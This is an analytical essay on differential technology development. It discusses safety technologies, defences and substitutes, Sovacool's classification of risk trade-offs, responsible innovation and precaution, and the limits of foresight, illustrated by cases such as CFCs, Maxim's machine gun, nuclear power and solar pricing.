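One alternative to compulsion is to make a safer product that customers prefer. The law review article *Technologies of Violence* asks whether private demand could encourage gunmakers to develop safer guns. The record is discouraging, since innovation has most consistently made guns more lethal. Buyers probably want a gun that never fires by accident, but many will worry, like the Pentagon, about a lock that fails when they need the weapon.

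Safety technologies also have to arrive early because, unlike most defences, they often do little good if added after designers have settled a product's main features. Sandberg quotes an engineers' maxim that security should be "built in, not bolt-on". He calls this a small-scale form of differential technology development, and he thinks it applies even more strongly to how an organisation handles security.

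### Getting a defence to the people at risk

Defensive technology can protect people without the consent of those who create the danger. Sandberg suggests that the first to try this may have been the Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi in China's Warring States period. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours, and they also developed methods of defensive warfare, taught them to others, and went to the aid of cities under attack. They hoped that wars of aggression would become impractical if enough cities could resist a siege.

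Like the Mohists, modern defenders have to spread their knowledge as well as develop it. The campaign group PauseAI describes the difficulty in *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*. When someone finds a flaw in software, its developers have to write and publish a fix, and then every user has to install it. This can take months, during which an attacker can exploit the flaw. Vaccines likewise protect nobody until they have been manufactured and distributed.

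A defence that reaches only some people or computers can help a lot or very little, depending on the danger. If 95% of a million computers are patched, an attacker can still search automatically for the other 50,000 and attack them. But if a vaccine that blocks transmission makes 95% of a population immune, the virus may run out of people to infect, leaving the other 5% fairly safe even without the vaccine. A funder choosing between two defences should therefore consider how many people each will reach and what happens to the rest, as well as how well it works in a laboratory.

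Sandberg advises looking for a simple technology that acts directly on the problem and spreads easily, since wide use also tends to lower its price and make it more acceptable. He warns that people may prefer an appealing alternative that does nothing about the risk. During an epidemic, for instance, a comfortable mask that barely filters the air could easily outsell a good one.

Uneven distribution of defensive technologies can make matters worse for those left out. *Thinking Out Loud* suggests that a country with advanced defences, even something as ordinary as air conditioning, might pursue riskier development than it would if fully exposed to the consequences. The post recommends raising the lowest level of protection before improving the highest.

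Human opponents also respond to defences. *doubting deterrence by denial*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that progress in missile defence during the Cold War led the United States and the Soviet Union to diversify their means of attack. An opponent may even attack sooner. *Beyond Defensive Technology* describes a hypothetical country that builds excellent bunkers. The country might become more willing to start wars, or its enemies might attack before the bunkers are finished. Accidents and natural processes such as floods don't respond strategically, so defences against them are generally more dependable than defences against people.

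*Beyond Defensive Technology* proposes a much wider definition of defence than the one in the restated principle. It counts any technology that preserves the status quo, whether by preventing a disturbance, predicting it, or helping people recover from it. Fire sprinklers qualify, although no hostile person or dangerous technology need be involved. The post readily accepts the awkward conclusion that technology which preserves the status quo also protects bad regimes. For example, software that predicts unrest can help a dictator prevent a justified rebellion.

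The narrower definition makes this problem easier to see but doesn't remove it. To call the dictator's software defensive, its supporters would have to name the risk it reduces, which is that his subjects might overthrow him. Other people could then say whether they wanted that risk reduced.

### Substitutes and the risks they bring

A substitute lets people keep the benefit of the original technology, so it should meet less resistance than a ban. But it has to be good enough and cheap enough for people to choose it, and early solar power was neither for most purposes. Funders also have to decide which benefit the substitute should preserve.

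*How do you substitute a chemical or material?* illustrates the choice with bisphenol A (BPA), which makes the print appear on many paper receipts but raises health concerns. A manufacturer could replace BPA with its close relative BPS, which does the same job but may have similar dangers. Thermal paper needs a developer like these, but ordinary paper doesn't, so a shop could avoid both chemicals by changing its printer. It could also ask whether customers need paper receipts at all. Describing the benefit more broadly gives funders more substitutes to choose from, though the additional ones are likely to require more people to change what they do.

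Even a successful substitute can cause unintended harms. Sovacool looked for such harms in three technologies meant to slow climate change: household and community solar power, battery electric cars, and home renovations that reduce energy use. He searched for English-language work from 2005 to 2024 on theories of risk, on examples of one risk replacing another, and on the three technologies themselves. He chose the 75 general examples for variety, so they aren't a representative sample.

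He sorted the results with a classification by Graham and Wiener, who had asked whether the new risk was of the same kind as the old one and whether it fell on the same people. (One passage in Sovacool's paper swaps the meanings of "substitution" and "transfer", but his results follow the meanings given here.)

| Type of trade-off | General examples | Solar power | Electric cars | Home renovation |
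|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset: same risk, same people | 19 | Households use more electricity once they have panels | Owners drive further | Households use more energy after the work |
| Substitution: new risk, same people | 25 | Electric shocks while cleaning panels | Roads and car parks take space from walking and cycling | Mould and radon indoors |
| Transfer: same risk, other people | 14 | Other households share the cost of upgrading the grid | Pollution moves from exhaust pipes to power stations | Rising property values displace poorer residents |
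| Transformation: new risk, other people | 17 | Forced labour in the supply chain | Job losses among makers of engines | Installers fall from heights |

Each of the 75 general examples fitted one type, but each of the three low-carbon technologies produced all four types. Sovacool identified 36 trade-offs, 12 for each technology. The totals are probably equal because of how he selected the trade-offs, so they don't show that the technologies are equally risky.

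Offsets are the most serious problem with calling a technology a "substitute", because they increase the risk that the technology was supposed to reduce. Suppose each use of a substitute carries a fraction *r* of the original's risk. If people use it *k* times as much as they used the original, the total risk is multiplied by *rk*, so the substitute reduces the risk only if *k* is less than 1/*r*.

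Extra driving can offset much of the carbon saving from electric cars. Sovacool cites estimates that they emit 40% to 60% less carbon dioxide than conventional cars, and research in which owners drove them almost 65% more than older conventional cars. If the lower estimate applies to each mile, *r* is 0.6 and total emissions are 0.6 × 1.65, or 99% of the original amount. With the higher estimate, *r* is 0.4 and the total is 66%, a reduction of 34%. The true loss of savings is probably smaller, because a 65% increase is very large and some of those miles may have moved from a household's other car. Cleaner electricity would also lower *r*.

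The other three types of trade-off affect whether a technology is worth having, but not whether it is a substitute with respect to the named risk. A solar panel still reduces emissions even if its owner gets an electric shock while cleaning it. The phrase "featuring less risk" in the definition of a substitute could mean less of the named risk or less risk altogether. The later abstracts refer to specific risks, which favours the first meaning. In that case, a funder has to judge the other risks separately.

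Sovacool makes clear that his lists cannot settle that judgement. He left out the benefits of the three technologies and the risks of continuing without them, which include worse climate change. Some entries are also odd as risks to society. For instance, lower profits for electricity companies are partly to be expected if people succeed in using less electricity.

He recommends that decision-makers compare risks by their probability, severity and timing, the number of people exposed, who suffers the harm, and the quality of the evidence. An extra one-in-a-million chance of cancer would lead to an expected 0.001 cases among 1,000 people who renovate their homes, but 200 cases among 200 million people. A trade-off that looks trivial in a trial can therefore become important if the substitute is widely adopted.

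### Substitutes for weapons

*Beyond Defensive Technology* extends the idea of substitutes to weapons. It recommends technologies that achieve the intended result with the least suffering and the most reversible effects possible. For example, police might use tasers or rubber bullets instead of guns, and armies might use landmines that biodegrade or deactivate themselves after a certain time. According to the post, people have thought a lot about milder alternatives to guns, but much less about alternatives to missiles, sanctions or cyberattacks. A reader mentions the argument that a cyberattack can itself be a substitute, because it lets a state pursue political aims less provocatively than war would.

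The examples belong to different categories. A taser is a substitute for a gun, while a timer that deactivates a landmine is a safety technology because it modifies the mine. In both cases, what the user wants can be separated from what other people fear. A police officer usually wants to stop someone, which doesn't require killing them. An army wants to keep the enemy off a piece of ground during a battle, and gains little if the mine kills a farmer ten years later. A substitute for a missile is much harder to find because its owner wants the destruction.

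The post warns that people may use less harmful weapons more often, just as they may drive more miles in electric cars. If a gun kills 30 of every 100 people officers shoot with it, and a taser kills one in every 1,000, officers would have to use tasers 300 times as often to kill as many people. That seems unlikely, so the taser is a good substitute if the risk in question is death. It may be a bad one if the risk is unnecessary police violence, because an officer with a taser may use it on someone who would otherwise have been talked into cooperating. The numbers are much less reassuring for cyberattacks. If each were a tenth as likely as a missile strike to start a war, states would cancel the benefit by launching ten cyberattacks for every missile strike they replaced.

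As a possible remedy, the post describes hypothetical weapons that stop working if their owner uses them to provoke an unjust conflict, and bunkers that destroy themselves if their owner starts a war illegitimately. These would be safety technologies, but the post acknowledges that organisations are very unlikely to accept equipment with such a back door. An army that worries about a faulty lock has even more reason to refuse a weapon that works only if someone else approves of the war.

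## What the principle takes from responsible innovation and what it adds

Even when a funder names the risk it wants to reduce, other people may think a different risk matters more. Responsible innovation, the tradition in which Sandbrink and his co-authors placed their principle in 2022, is largely about who should take part in such decisions and how early.

### Steering technologies early

*Governing beyond the project* (Smith, Schäfer and Bernstein, 2023) traces responsible innovation to the mid-2000s, when social scientists were studying nanoscience, synthetic biology and geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate). These fields were so new that public debate might still change them, whereas regulators who wait for proof of harm often face an established industry.

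One early version was anticipatory governance, which Daniel Barben, Erik Fisher, Cynthia Selin and David Guston set out in 2008. It combines three activities. Researchers imagine several ways a technology could develop, members of the public discuss what they would want from it, and social scientists work alongside engineers in the laboratory, where they can influence design decisions. Guston later described the goal as "bending the long arc of technoscience more toward humane ends" (quoted in Urueña 2023, *Enacting anticipatory heuristics*).

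"Anticipation" here means exploring possible futures rather than predicting one. Urueña explains that these writers reject prediction as a basis for governance because they think the future is open and forecasts tend to help preserve the status quo. A group might write four incompatible stories about life with a new technology, hoping to discover what its members have been taking for granted. Supporters hope this will ease the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to steer when its effects are hardest to foresee.

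Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) developed the best-known framework for the UK Research Councils, the country's public research funders, partly through work on one of the first major geoengineering research projects. It has four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. For the developers of the self-spreading wildlife vaccines that Sandbrink criticized, anticipation would mean considering how the vaccine might evolve or cross a border. Reflexivity would mean examining their own assumptions, such as the belief that wildlife is the right place to fight the disease. Inclusion would mean involving outsiders, perhaps people who hunt the animals. Responsiveness would mean changing the design, or abandoning it, if what they learned gave them good reason to.

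In their chapter *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues stressed that reflection should cover the purposes of science as well as its products. They also conceded that responsible innovation "lacks definition and clarity". Ten years later, *Responsible innovation scholarship*, a review of just over 300 articles in the field's main journal, listed over 60 related approaches and still called the concept contested. It is therefore risky to generalize about what responsible innovation leaves out.

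### The European version

The philosopher René von Schomberg promoted the idea inside the European Commission, usually as "responsible research and innovation". He wanted research policy to pursue good outcomes as well as avoid harm, and he drew those outcomes from goals already in the European Union's treaties, such as sustainable development. On this view, a funder should consider whether even a safe project serves a public purpose.

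According to Smith and colleagues, this vision struggled against rival slogans within the Commission, including "citizen science" and a list of "keys" to responsible innovation. In *Responsible Innovation*, Lucien von Schomberg lists the Commission's themes as open access, gender equality, science education, ethical standards in experiments and democratic governance. An applicant can address most of these in a single project, for instance by promising to publish the results openly, but only democratic governance might lead a funder to reconsider which technologies to support.

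By the mid-2010s the Commission was giving less priority to public debate before research began, and more to citizens' participation in the research itself. Its plans for 2018 to 2020 made responsible innovation a theme for every programme, but programme managers had little guidance on how to apply it. Administrators often just relabelled the part of the application form on ethical, legal and social questions.

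Horizon Europe, the EU research programme in force in 2025 and 2026, was announced in 2018 with a budget of €95 billion. Its official description sets out "missions" on problems such as cancer, clean transport and plastic in the oceans, to be designed with citizens, member states and the European Parliament. Much of the older aspiration survives there under other names. A mission can also do some of what Sandbrink and his co-authors wanted, because a funder with a mission for clean transport has a reason to back several substitutes for petrol engines and to compare them.

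Responsible innovation now seems to be more of a background expectation in European policy than something that determines what gets funded. Lucien von Schomberg thinks that its social purpose conflicts with maximizing economic growth. *Exploring the Geopolitical Limits of Responsible Innovation and Technology Assessment* (2024) argues that both fields urgently need revamping.

### Safe-by-design and precaution

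Two related ideas overlap with the restated principle. The first, safe-by-design, concerns safety alone. *Safe-by-Design in Engineering* describes it as trying to anticipate risks during innovation, because preventing harm is better than remedying it. *Adopting Safe-by-Design in Science and Engineering Academia* traces it to safety engineering as well as responsible innovation, and adds that it covers a technology's whole life cycle. Safe-by-design is a good way to produce safety technologies, but it normally starts with a particular product. A chemist who follows it will try to make a solvent less toxic, and may never consider whether a change in another industry could make the solvent unnecessary.

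The precautionary principle, in its usual form, holds that governments may act against a serious threat without conclusive proof of harm. *Precaution, Responsible Innovation and Beyond* reports critics' objection that the principle addresses the risks of new technology but neglects those of regulation. The OECD observes that people have invoked it in energy policy to justify decisions that arguably owed more to politics and existing fears than to deliberation. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, complains that many critics of precaution pay little attention to what it involves in practice. He writes that the usual alternative is to assign a single probability to each of a set of supposedly well-defined outcomes. Sandbrink's proposal to score research projects for dual-use risk is open to a similar complaint.

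Precaution can mean supporting a substitute technology early instead of banning the original. The Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch body that studies technology and society, suggests in *Do not only apply precaution afterwards* that governments could have responded to early uncertainty about plastics by encouraging companies to do more research on biodegradable ones. The restated principle is more useful than precaution for deciding which technology to act on, since precaution mainly concerns how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

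### The argument for portfolios

The 2022 preprint *Differential technology development* criticizes responsible innovation for mostly shaping individual technologies. It adds that some technologies make others safer or can replace them, and concludes from both points that governments and other funders should look across a portfolio of technologies. Sandberg's chapter of the same title describes such a portfolio as "a system with internal interactions that can be helpfully exploited".

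Probably nobody would deny the second premise, but an example shows how much it matters. Suppose a new industrial process would bring a country 8 units of benefit a year and cause 10 units of harm. A leak detector would cost 3 units to develop and reduce the harm to 2 units a year. A regulator who considers only the process would forbid it, because it causes a net loss of 2 units a year. The detector has no use without the process, so a funder who considers it alone would reject it. Together, the process and the detector would have been worth 6 units a year after the initial cost.

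The order matters as well. Over ten years, the country gains 57 units if the detector is ready at the start. If the detector takes five years to develop, the country gains 17 units by allowing the process immediately and 27 by delaying it until the detector is ready.

A regulator could avoid part of this problem by approving the process only if its operators install a detector. But regulators rarely control research budgets, so somebody else has to fund the detector's development, preferably years before anyone needs it. This is the best argument for considering the portfolio as a whole.

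The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone. In the example, somebody also has to know in advance that the detector will work, and somebody has to be able to hold back the process. Sandbrink and his co-authors acknowledge that using the principle requires foresight and influence over timing.

### Was responsible innovation about single technologies?

Smith and colleagues offer good evidence that the first premise accurately describes practice. They interviewed 47 people involved in responsible innovation, mostly in Britain and the European Union, and observed funding organisations that were developing policies on it between 2018 and 2021. They found that funders had largely delegated the work to researchers within projects. An American programme on synthetic cells, for example, required every application to include at least one bioethics researcher. That researcher could influence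 how a team built its cells, but the funder had already decided to build cells.

One interviewee, a senior lecturer, said almost the same thing as the preprint: "Responsible innovation is often framed in terms of individual technologies". But the lecturer added that social scientists had really been calling for a fresh look at the problems these products were supposed to solve, which is a different remedy from comparing technologies with one another.

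Another researcher's experience illustrates the difference. A team with a grant for energy research in a poor area asked the local communities what they needed, and their biggest priority was water. The team could only offer to put them in touch with water charities and discuss how energy might help with water. A funder that considered a portfolio of energy technologies might have preferred solar panels to diesel generators, which would have been an improvement but wouldn't have met the communities' need for water.

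The interviews are limited evidence. Thirty-three of the interviewees worked in the humanities or social sciences, and several felt that projects had pushed aside their wider questions, so they had reason to call the system narrow. Smith and colleagues do not claim their cases are formally representative. Their account of the funders' rules is more persuasive because it also draws on observation and published work.

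A project is also much smaller than a technology. A government could stop relying on individual projects and run a single national programme for synthetic biology, with excellent public consultation, without comparing synthetic biology with other technologies. Smith and colleagues want funders to change how they set agendas, write calls for proposals, create spaces for discussion and evaluate results. Those changes could help a funder manage a portfolio, but a funder could also make them without having one.

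The first premise is weaker as a claim about ideas, because scholars had considered whole paths of development long before 2022. Stirling (2024), in *Responsibility and the hidden politics of directionality*, dates discussion of the direction of innovation to a 1962 work by Nelson and cites his own 1994 work on it. He compares innovation to a vector, a quantity with a direction as well as a size. *Accelerating Innovation*, a commentary on regenerative medicine, similarly urges policymakers to pay attention to the direction of innovation instead of its rate.

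Although the principle is about timing, it is consistent with this advice because the relative speeds of technologies determine the direction of innovation. Suppose a country makes four units of progress a year in coal technology and two in solar power. Doubling both figures would bring it to the same mix of technologies sooner, while swapping them would lead to a different mix without changing the total. Differential technology development is therefore one way to change the direction of innovation, and researchers in Stirling's field had already made the general case for doing that.

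Smith and colleagues describe earlier work that adapted portfolio analysis, usually an economic method, to compare lines of research in health and food security with social needs. They add that it is less clear how a funder should use the resulting maps to make decisions. The restated principle offers funders a rule of thumb, which is to get the protective technology first. This rule is a more distinctive contribution than the advice to look beyond single technologies.

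Responsible innovation has also continued to widen its scope. A conference abstract published by NomadIT (2024) responds to calls for a "systemic turn" in the field by studying the "innovation ecosystem" around a project in next-generation computing. An ecosystem in this sense consists mainly of organisations such as companies, universities and funders. Someone could study it thoroughly without considering how one technology changes the risks of another.

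### The four dimensions compared

The published abstracts of the restated principle contain clear counterparts to anticipation and responsiveness, two of the four dimensions. They contain a much weaker counterpart to reflexivity and none to inclusion.

| Dimension | Responsible innovation | The restated principle |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Explore several possible futures | Judge which technologies raise or lower a risk |
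| Reflexivity | Question one's own purposes and assumptions | Consider alternatives to a favoured technology |
| Inclusion | Involve the public and other outsiders | Not mentioned in the abstracts |
| Responsiveness | Change or stop the work in light of what people learn | Advance, delay or halt technologies |

Both responsible innovation and the restated principle call for anticipation, but the word can refer to different activities. A story about the future may be useful to a discussion group even if it never comes true, but a funder who delays a technology because of a false story has done harm. The restated principle therefore needs something closer to prediction, which many writers on anticipatory governance wanted to avoid. The distinction between anticipation and prediction is not perfectly sharp, since Nordmann's *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* describes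 anticipatory governance as a kind of preparedness based on knowledge of what may come.

The restated principle improves on the usual idea of responsiveness. Researchers who discover a danger in their own project can redesign it or stop. A funder with a portfolio of projects can also pay another team to develop a defence or a substitute, which may be easier than persuading the first team to stop.

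Reflexivity and inclusion matter most when people disagree about goals. The subtitle of *Responsible Research and Innovation* (Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe, 2012) includes both serving society and involving it: "Science for Society, with Society". *Risk-sensitive innovation* appeared in the same journal, *Science and Public Policy*, twelve years later. Its abstract describes ways to protect society but not how society would take part.

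In practice, responsible innovation also often falls short of its ambition. Urueña examined 17 anticipation exercises and found that most focused on a technology's possible impacts. Only five explicitly questioned its purposes, and two of those did so only after projections about the technology had framed the discussion. The sample was small and exploratory, but it suggests that the restated principle is no narrower than much existing work in responsible innovation.

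### Who decides what counts as a substitute?

Participation should be part of how a funder chooses technologies, because experts cannot apply the principle's definitions without deciding matters on which they have no special authority. To call a technology a substitute, for instance, they have to decide which benefits count.

Smith and colleagues point out, for example, that if policymakers see food security as a problem of low yields, genome editing looks like a solution. If they see it as a matter of farmers' access to and control over their means of production, changes to land ownership and seed licences look better.

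Suppose a funder wants to reduce the harm from a pesticide. A gene-edited crop that resists the pest would give the same harvest with less spraying, so a panel of plant scientists could reasonably call it a substitute. But a farmer who now saves seed from each harvest might have to buy the new seed under licence every year. She would grow as much food but lose some of her independence. If she said the new crop did not provide the same benefits, the scientists could not refute her with a field trial.

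Listening to such concerns can change which technologies people develop. OpenPlant, a British research centre, responded to public worries about the privatization of plant science by prioritizing technologies that don't depend on restrictive intellectual property. It also developed a legal agreement for sharing biological materials openly. It would have had no reason to do either if it had ranked technologies only by environmental risk.

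Stirling's work offers a more general version of the objection. He distinguishes driving innovation towards a given end from steering it towards one chosen more openly, and argues that societies contain many equally legitimate ends. He regards neutrality as an illusion, and warns that powerful interests like to present the path they favour as the only one. The restated principle helps a funder find a way to reduce a risk it has already picked, but not decide which risk to pick, and a funder could easily mistake its own priorities for everyone's.

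The problem is worse for delays than for new defences, because an unwanted defence mostly wastes the funder's money, while halting a medical technology may deprive patients of a treatment. Those patients have a strong claim to be heard before a regulator halts it.

Sandberg's chapter suggests a partial answer, which is that people often disagree about whether a technology is good or bad, but "often less on what makes things safer". This is plausible for seat belts, since almost everyone wants to survive a crash. It helps less with the farmer, who might accept that the new crop is safer and still object to it.

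Sandberg's point is most convincing when the risk is a catastrophe. Funders don't need to consult the public to learn that a deliberate pandemic would be terrible, and detailed public discussion of how one might begin could itself be dangerous. People may still disagree about how much useful research to give up, or who should bear the burden of a delay, but they agree on the most important goal. The objection therefore became stronger when Sandbrink and his co-authors extended Bostrom's principle, which was mainly about existential risk, to slow and contested harms.

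The 2023 revision of *Differential technology development* describes the approach as only "one lens" for generating options, which others can then consider more fully. This modest claim is the paper's best reply to anyone who feared that a committee of experts would rank technologies by risk and put the ranking straight into effect. A public body could take the committee's list, hear from farmers or patients, and reject every item on it.

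But in the reply, the wider discussion comes after the options have been set out, and by then somebody has already chosen the risk. The team with the energy grant consulted the people it hoped to help, but learned what they wanted too late to do much about it.

A better procedure would involve the public twice. People outside the funding body would first help to decide which risks to reduce and which benefits to preserve. Experts would then look for technologies that meet those aims, and a wider group would weigh the results. The first stage has precedents. The Netherlands has long-standing arrangements that let citizens frame scientific questions, and the UK research councils have involved the public in setting agendas for nanotechnology and synthetic biology. The full procedure would take time, which matters if a dangerous technology is close to being developed. It would also need funders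 to persist, but Smith and colleagues found that funding organisations tend to experiment briefly after a controversy and then return to their established procedures.

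## Anticipating which technologies raise or lower a risk

Even if everyone agrees on which risk to reduce, somebody has to work out which technologies raise it and which would lower it. The restated principle depends on somebody being able to "anticipate or identify impacts", as the 2022 preprint *Differential technology development* puts it. A funder who anticipates an impact predicts it before people use the technology, whereas one who identifies an impact may only notice damage that has already begun. Prediction is harder, but it leaves more time to prepare something safer.

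### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but at that stage "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are clear, "control has become costly and slow", because customers and companies have come to depend on the technology.

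Chlorofluorocarbons, which replaced poisonous refrigerants, fit the Collingridge dilemma closely. Their chemical stability made them attractive, as Brink News points out, and it also let them survive long enough to reach the ozone layer. A careful regulator in the 1930s could have tested them for flammability and toxicity, and they would have passed. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the danger to ozone in 1974, but the Montreal Protocol, which restricts these chemicals, did not take effect until 1989.

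The restated principle makes the dilemma's control problem easier but prediction harder. When it is too late to withdraw a harmful technology, a funder can still pay for a substitute or a defence, but it must then predict the effects of at least two technologies. If it has a 70% chance of judging each one correctly, and the two judgements are independent, it will be right about both only 49% of the time.

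Genus and Stirling (2018) argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. These writers usually draw from the dilemma the advice to watch for mistakes and stay able to correct them. Collingridge also wanted people to choose technologies that limit the damage from mistakes, since he thought mistakes were unavoidable. He recommended keeping several options available, preferring those with low fixed costs, and building many small units instead of a few large ones. His case studies included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, all slow to build and expensive to abandon.

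Several small installations usually cost more in total than one large one. Suppose a country can build one large protective plant for 100 units of money, or ten small ones that do the same work for 12 units each. If the technology works, the small plants cost 20 units more. If the first small plant reveals a fatal flaw, the country can stop after spending 12 units instead of 100. The small plants are therefore cheaper on average if the chance of such a flaw is more than about 19%.

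Collingridge also used the term "hedging circle" to explain how forecasts can go wrong without anyone noticing. Energy planners assume high demand as a precaution and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more energy because it is plentiful, so the forecast seems correct, and the planners never learn whether saving energy would have been cheaper.

Experts can mislead others too, especially if one of them dominates a field. Genus and Stirling give the example of Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge's remedy was to expect experts to disagree and let them argue openly. A funder following this advice would be wary of Sandbrink's suggestion that experts seek a consensus on the risks of research, and would at least want to see the disagreements behind the final score.

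But society can learn only from mistakes it survives. Unlike a faulty plant, which an operator can shut down, a virus that has begun to spread can't be recalled. Genus and Stirling acknowledge that Collingridge's preference for small steps is also poorly suited to problems that demand large, urgent changes, such as climate change.

### Failures of foresight

Sandberg's chapter *Differential technology development* describes a famous failure of prediction. The writer Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, whether it would make war more terrible. Maxim answered, "No, it will make war impossible." Machine guns then killed enormous numbers of soldiers in the First World War. Maxim could reasonably predict what the gun would do to attacking troops, but he misjudged how governments and generals would respond. Because he was selling the guns, he had little reason to look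 for that mistake.

The other failure concerns the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, who studied how surfaces reflect radar in the 1960s. Officials told him that his work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let it be published openly. American engineers translated it and used it to develop stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. Ben Rich, who ran the Skunk Works, a secret American laboratory, later called it "the idea that redefined aerial warfare", as The Moscow Times reported in *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth*.

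The censors would have had to guess that engineers in another country would one day use the mathematics in "Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction" to choose the shape of an aircraft.

Sandberg concludes that foresight is often unreliable but not hopeless. He argues that solar power is fairly obviously good on the whole and that a new, long-lived environmental toxin is fairly obviously bad. But these are very easy cases, and Maxim and the censors are memorable because they were so wrong. None of these examples shows how often people get such judgements right.

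Nuclear power is a more worrying case for anyone who hopes to delay the right technology. Collingridge thought it showed his dilemma more strongly than anything else, and many people expected catastrophe. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016), which reviews about forty years of experience with such risks, reports that the Chernobyl accident killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards and will probably cause about 4,000 more early deaths from cancer. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. A government that held back nuclear power because it seemed to increase risk, and burned more coal as a result, would probably have caused more deaths than it prevented.

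But the early fears may help to explain the good record. Nuclear accidents frightened people so much that strict controls met no serious political opposition, and engineers built in several layers of protection. A prediction of disaster can look mistaken because it helped to prevent the disaster. Parson also cautions that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare accidents, and that the risks from waste and weapons remained unresolved.

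### When foresight is easier

Sandberg identifies three circumstances in which people can anticipate a technology's effects more reliably. One is when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than an ordinary bomb, because nuclear reactions release millions of times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones. The danger of making a potential pandemic virus more transmissible is similarly obvious.

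A defining feature is only informative if people understand how it could do harm. Stability was a defining feature of chlorofluorocarbons, but it seemed like an advantage until chemists worked out what happens to the molecules in the stratosphere. Parson's cases support this. Regulators coped fairly well with new technologies that do harm in familiar ways, such as a new kind of factory that emits a known pollutant. They had much more trouble when scientists discovered a new way for something to do harm, even if the technology was old, as with smog from car exhausts, acid rain, and chemicals that disrupt hormones at very low concentrations.

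Incremental progress also makes a technology's effects easier to foresee, because people can extrapolate from what earlier versions did. Sandberg gives the example of large language models, which would foreseeably enable new scams and disinformation by extending what existing language software could do. Steady price trends help for the same reason. If the cost of reading a person's DNA halved every year, a test that costs $1,000 today would cost about $1 in ten years. Anyone could then afford to test a stranger's used coffee cup, so Sandberg expects it will become almost impossible to keep a genome private. The price trend can't be used to predict how many people would want to do this or how the law would respond, which is the kind of question Maxim got wrong.

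The last circumstance is slow or uneven spread, which lets people observe a technology's effects before it is used everywhere. Cars spread over decades, so engineers could study crashes and add seat belts and airbags to later models. They identified the danger more than they anticipated it, and people were hurt or killed in the crashes they learned from. When a technology spreads in weeks, people don't have time to learn this way.

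Poor foresight also matters less when control is strong. In the early 1970s some biologists feared that combining DNA from different organisms might create something catastrophic. No one could say how likely that was, but the researchers belonged to a small community that relied heavily on public money. They halted the experiments while experts assessed the risk, then resumed them under tighter safety rules. Nothing terrible happened, though Parson admits that this might have been good management or just luck.

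### Whether the remedy will work

A funder also has to judge whether a protective technology will reduce the risk. In 2008 the science policy scholars Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson published three rules in *Nature* for recognizing social problems that technology can solve. They compared vaccination, a clear success, with the teaching of reading, where they thought technology had achieved much less. The table is based on the ASU News account, *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*.

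| Rule | Vaccination | Teaching children to read |
|---|---|---|
| The technology itself contains most of what is needed to solve the problem | A vaccine works reliably even in a badly run health system | Results depend on training, incentives and how schools work |
| People can judge the effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria | Its effectiveness is hard to dispute, so doctors, parents and insurers can coordinate | No method has achieved lasting or widespread dominance |
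| Research improves a standardized technical core that already exists | Researchers have been improving vaccines for more than two centuries | There is no comparable core to improve |

This assessment of reading instruction is rather harsh, since many researchers would make an exception for phonics, which teaches children how letters correspond to sounds. But even phonics depends on how well the teacher uses it, whereas a vaccine only has to be injected competently.

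Sarewitz and Nelson did not oppose research on problems that fail these tests, but they wanted its supporters to describe it honestly, as exploration that may succeed only in the long run and could easily fail. This advice is useful for differential technology development because a protective technology that arrives twenty years late may offer no protection. Sandberg adopts the rules for the same purpose and notes that the second one excludes many human enhancement technologies because people disagree about what counts as an improvement.

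Explaining why vaccines succeeded is much easier than predicting which technology will succeed next. Sarewitz and Nelson also applied their rules to climate change. Hill reports in *Three rules for technological fixes* that they preferred research on removing carbon dioxide from the open air to research on low-carbon energy. *Sucking carbon out of the air* (Jones, 2008) also describes them as arguing that air capture was an effective way to tackle climate change. Their reasoning is that an air-capture machine removes the gas that causes the warming, and anyone can measure how much, whereas a solar panel reduces emissions only if somebody burns less fuel because of it.

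Solar power has done much better since then. Sandberg reports that the price of a panel falls by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubles, so after ten doublings a panel costs about 11% of its original price. Air capture has drawn severe criticism, notably in Romm's *Why direct air carbon capture and storage (DACCS) is not scalable* (2023). Romm is only one critic and the technology may yet improve, but the forecast looks poor so far. The rules are good for judging whether a technology would solve the problem if people could use enough of it. A funder also needs evidence about cost, and solar power's steady price trend was probably a better guide to that.

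### General-purpose technologies

Sandberg thinks differential technology development is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies such as electricity, computing and AI, because they are unpredictable and often have a complicated mixture of good and bad effects. They have thousands of uses, whereas a vaccine has one main use. Individual uses can still be predictable, and Sandberg calls AI-enabled scams very foreseeable. But predicting one use isn't enough to predict the technology's net effect, which depends on all its uses.

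Knowing for certain that a technology will have one serious misuse doesn't settle whether the world would be better off without it. For example, a technology might be certain to enable a fraud that does society 10 units of harm, but also have 15 other major uses, each equally likely to do 10 units of good or harm, independently of the rest. It would then have a 50% chance of doing more harm than good, a 20% chance of breaking even, and a 30% chance of doing more good than harm. Without the fraud, net harm and net benefit would each have a 50% chance.

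How much this matters depends on what the funder or regulator intends to do. A regulator who wants to delay the whole technology needs to know its net effect, since a delay would postpone all 16 uses, but a bank that wants to develop a fraud detector only needs to know that the fraud is coming. Similarly, experts can forecast how much AI will increase the risk of a biological attack without deciding whether AI is good for the world. The 2023 revision's focus on specific risks therefore suits general-purpose technologies better than sorting them into safe and dangerous ones.

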